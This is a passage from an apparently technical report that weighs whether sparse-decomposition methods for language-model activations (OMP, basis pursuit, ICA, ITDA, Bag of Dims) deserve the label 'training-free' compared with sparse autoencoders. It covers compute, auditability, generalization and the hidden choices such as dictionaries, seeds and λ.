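| One-step thresholding | Yes, except at ties | Yes | No | Yes, with low coherence and similar coefficients | No | No |
| Basis pursuit | Only once support and signs are known | Yes, by the simplex method | Yes | Yes, with low coherence | Only if several codes are optimal | No |
| OMP | Yes, except at ties | Yes | No | Yes, with low coherence | No | No |
| SAE | No | No | Not at ordinary widths | None for typical SAEs | Yes, on both | No, except for BatchTopK in training |
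| K-SVD | No | No | No | No general one | Yes, on the start | No |
| ITDA | In principle, except at ties | Yes | No | None known | Yes, on both | No |
| ICA | No | No | No | Only for related algorithms | Yes, on the start | No |

The ITDA and basis pursuit rows show most clearly that having a formula and being independent of arbitrary choices are separate properties. One could write an ITDA dictionary as an explicit, though enormous, expression in the activations, but the expression would depend on their order. Basis pursuit has no short formula, yet any two correct solvers agree whenever the optimum is unique.

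The last column hardly separates the methods. With its weights fixed, an SAE encoder processes one activation at a time, just as OMP does. BatchTopK SAEs are an exception during training, when they keep the largest outputs across a whole batch, so an activation with many strong features can leave fewer outputs for the other activations. They normally switch to a fixed cutoff after training.

### The case for keeping the label

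Researchers' main argument for these methods is that they need fewer computing resources. Liu and Han cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of SAEs, which took 4 to 16 billion training tokens per SAE, about 20 pebibytes of stored activations and over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. Leask and colleagues point out that its largest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have almost 5 billion parameters, while the language model has about 2 billion. By comparison, ICA Lens uses a million activations per layer, and Bag of Dims needs one forward pass per vocabulary token, which takes about 20 minutes on one GPU. The label "training-free" is useful if it means that one person can run the method in an afternoon.

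A method that needs little compute can still involve training, though. DB-KSVD takes minutes, and nobody would call it training-free. O'Neill and Klindt also note that a solver moves some of the computation to inference.

Nalagatla argues that training would add very little anyway. Over 175 categories, counting signs gave an average AUC of 0.9814, while a trained probe reached 0.9997. AUC is the chance that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member. In a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, like that of Qwen 3.5-4B, one of his models, an average of about 4,600 non-members would therefore outscore a given member under sign counting, compared with about 75 under the probe. Some of the probe's advantage could be overfitting, but the gap still matters to anyone who wants to pick out the 50 or so tokens in a category.

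The second argument is that simple methods are easier to audit. Liu and Han describe their workflow as auditable, and they test labels with pairs of similar prompts. One GPT-2 direction labeled "After" scored −22.4 on "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", but only −1.0 with "when" in place of "after". A researcher can realistically test a large share of 768 directions this way, but not of 131,072.

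The same tests work on SAEs, however. Liu and Han applied them to a public Gemma feature labeled "positive affirmations and encouragement". Its activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's passion for books, travel and beauty, 77.0 on a version about a man, and about 41 on a sentence about a man who loves cars and football. They conclude that the feature is closer to a gendered narrative than to encouragement. ICA is easier to audit mostly because it has few directions, which has little to do with training. Basis pursuit has a better claim to being easy to audit, since its certificate lets anyone check a code without trusting the software that produced it.

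The third argument is that a solver has no fitted encoder that could fail on unfamiliar inputs. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) develop this argument in detail in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. An encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data, whereas a solver uses only the activation and the dictionary. To test this, they held some combinations out of the training data. In their simplest illustration, the training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but features 1 and 3 appear together only in the test. On synthetic data, SAEs failed on new combinations across a range of training set sizes, numbers of features and sparsity levels. FISTA, a faster version of iterative soft thresholding, recovered the codes almost perfectly when it had the true dictionary.

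That result supports the argument only if the true dictionary is already known. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA on the SAE's own dictionary, the gap remained, because many of the learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. They conclude that the dictionary, not the encoder, is the limiting factor. Classical dictionary learning with FISTA found better atoms in small problems, but it also failed when there were many features. Removing the encoder therefore eliminates one source of failure on unfamiliar inputs, but the solver still depends on atoms learned from familiar data.

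Their results on real activations are more favourable to solvers. On a standard set of sparse-probing tasks, FISTA with a learned dictionary was the only unsupervised method that outperformed probes on the raw activations of Pythia-70M. It also outperformed TopK SAEs on all eight datasets for Gemma-2 2B. But since that dictionary was learned too, these results support a different kind of training at least as much as they support training-free methods.

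Even with a perfect dictionary, a solver can also return the wrong code for an unusual input. If a network adds e1, e2 and e3 from the running example, the activation is (1,1,1). Basis pursuit codes it as √3·d4, because that code has an L1 norm of about 1.73, while the correct code has an L1 norm of 3.

### The case against it

The papers discussed here don't dispute the label "training-free" itself, so the case against it is this report's analysis, though it draws on their findings. A training-free decomposition often only moves the arbitrary choices and the fitting to another stage, while readers will probably take the label to mean that it involves less of both than an SAE.

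The clearest example is the dictionary's origin. OMP on an SAE's decoder is training-free under the fourth definition, but the decoder's atoms were learned from a random initialization on perhaps billions of activations. When Nelson and colleagues changed the seed in their Pythia-160M experiment, OMP's codes changed more than the encoder's did. A reader who knew only that the solver was training-free would have no reason to expect this. The label "OMP codes on an SAE dictionary" is barely longer and makes it clear that the dictionary was trained.

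The label also groups methods with very different abilities. The code that ICA returns is a linear function of the centred and rescaled activation, while OMP and basis pursuit are nonlinear. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare how many dimensions linear and nonlinear methods need to recover k active features out of m. For suitably random dictionaries, nonlinear recovery needs on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions, while linear recovery needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k). With 100 of a million features active, they estimate about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical language model has around 4,096. These estimates assume that the unknown constants in both formulas are 1, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But if they are even roughly right, a nonlinear solver with the correct dictionary could recover all the active features in a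 layer where no linear method could. This difference seems more important than whether either method involved training.

These methods also have settings, such as ITDA's error threshold, SpLiCE's word list and the convergence rule in ICA Lens. Bag of Dims adds another when it searches for features without labels, because it starts from a random token and collects the 20 tokens whose signs are most similar. Nalagatla tried 1,500 starting tokens on each of four language models, and every one produced a feature. He takes this as a sign that the method doesn't depend on carefully chosen examples. It could also mean that the criterion is easy to satisfy, in which case the list of features would depend heavily on which tokens the search started from.

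Even with a fixed dictionary and a deterministic solver, the choice of λ can determine the explanation. In the running example, the lasso at λ = 0.25 describes x = (1,1,0) with e1, e2 and a little of d4. At λ = 1 the code is only 0.15·d4, and above λ = 1.15 it is empty. Each code is the unique optimum for its λ and has a valid certificate.
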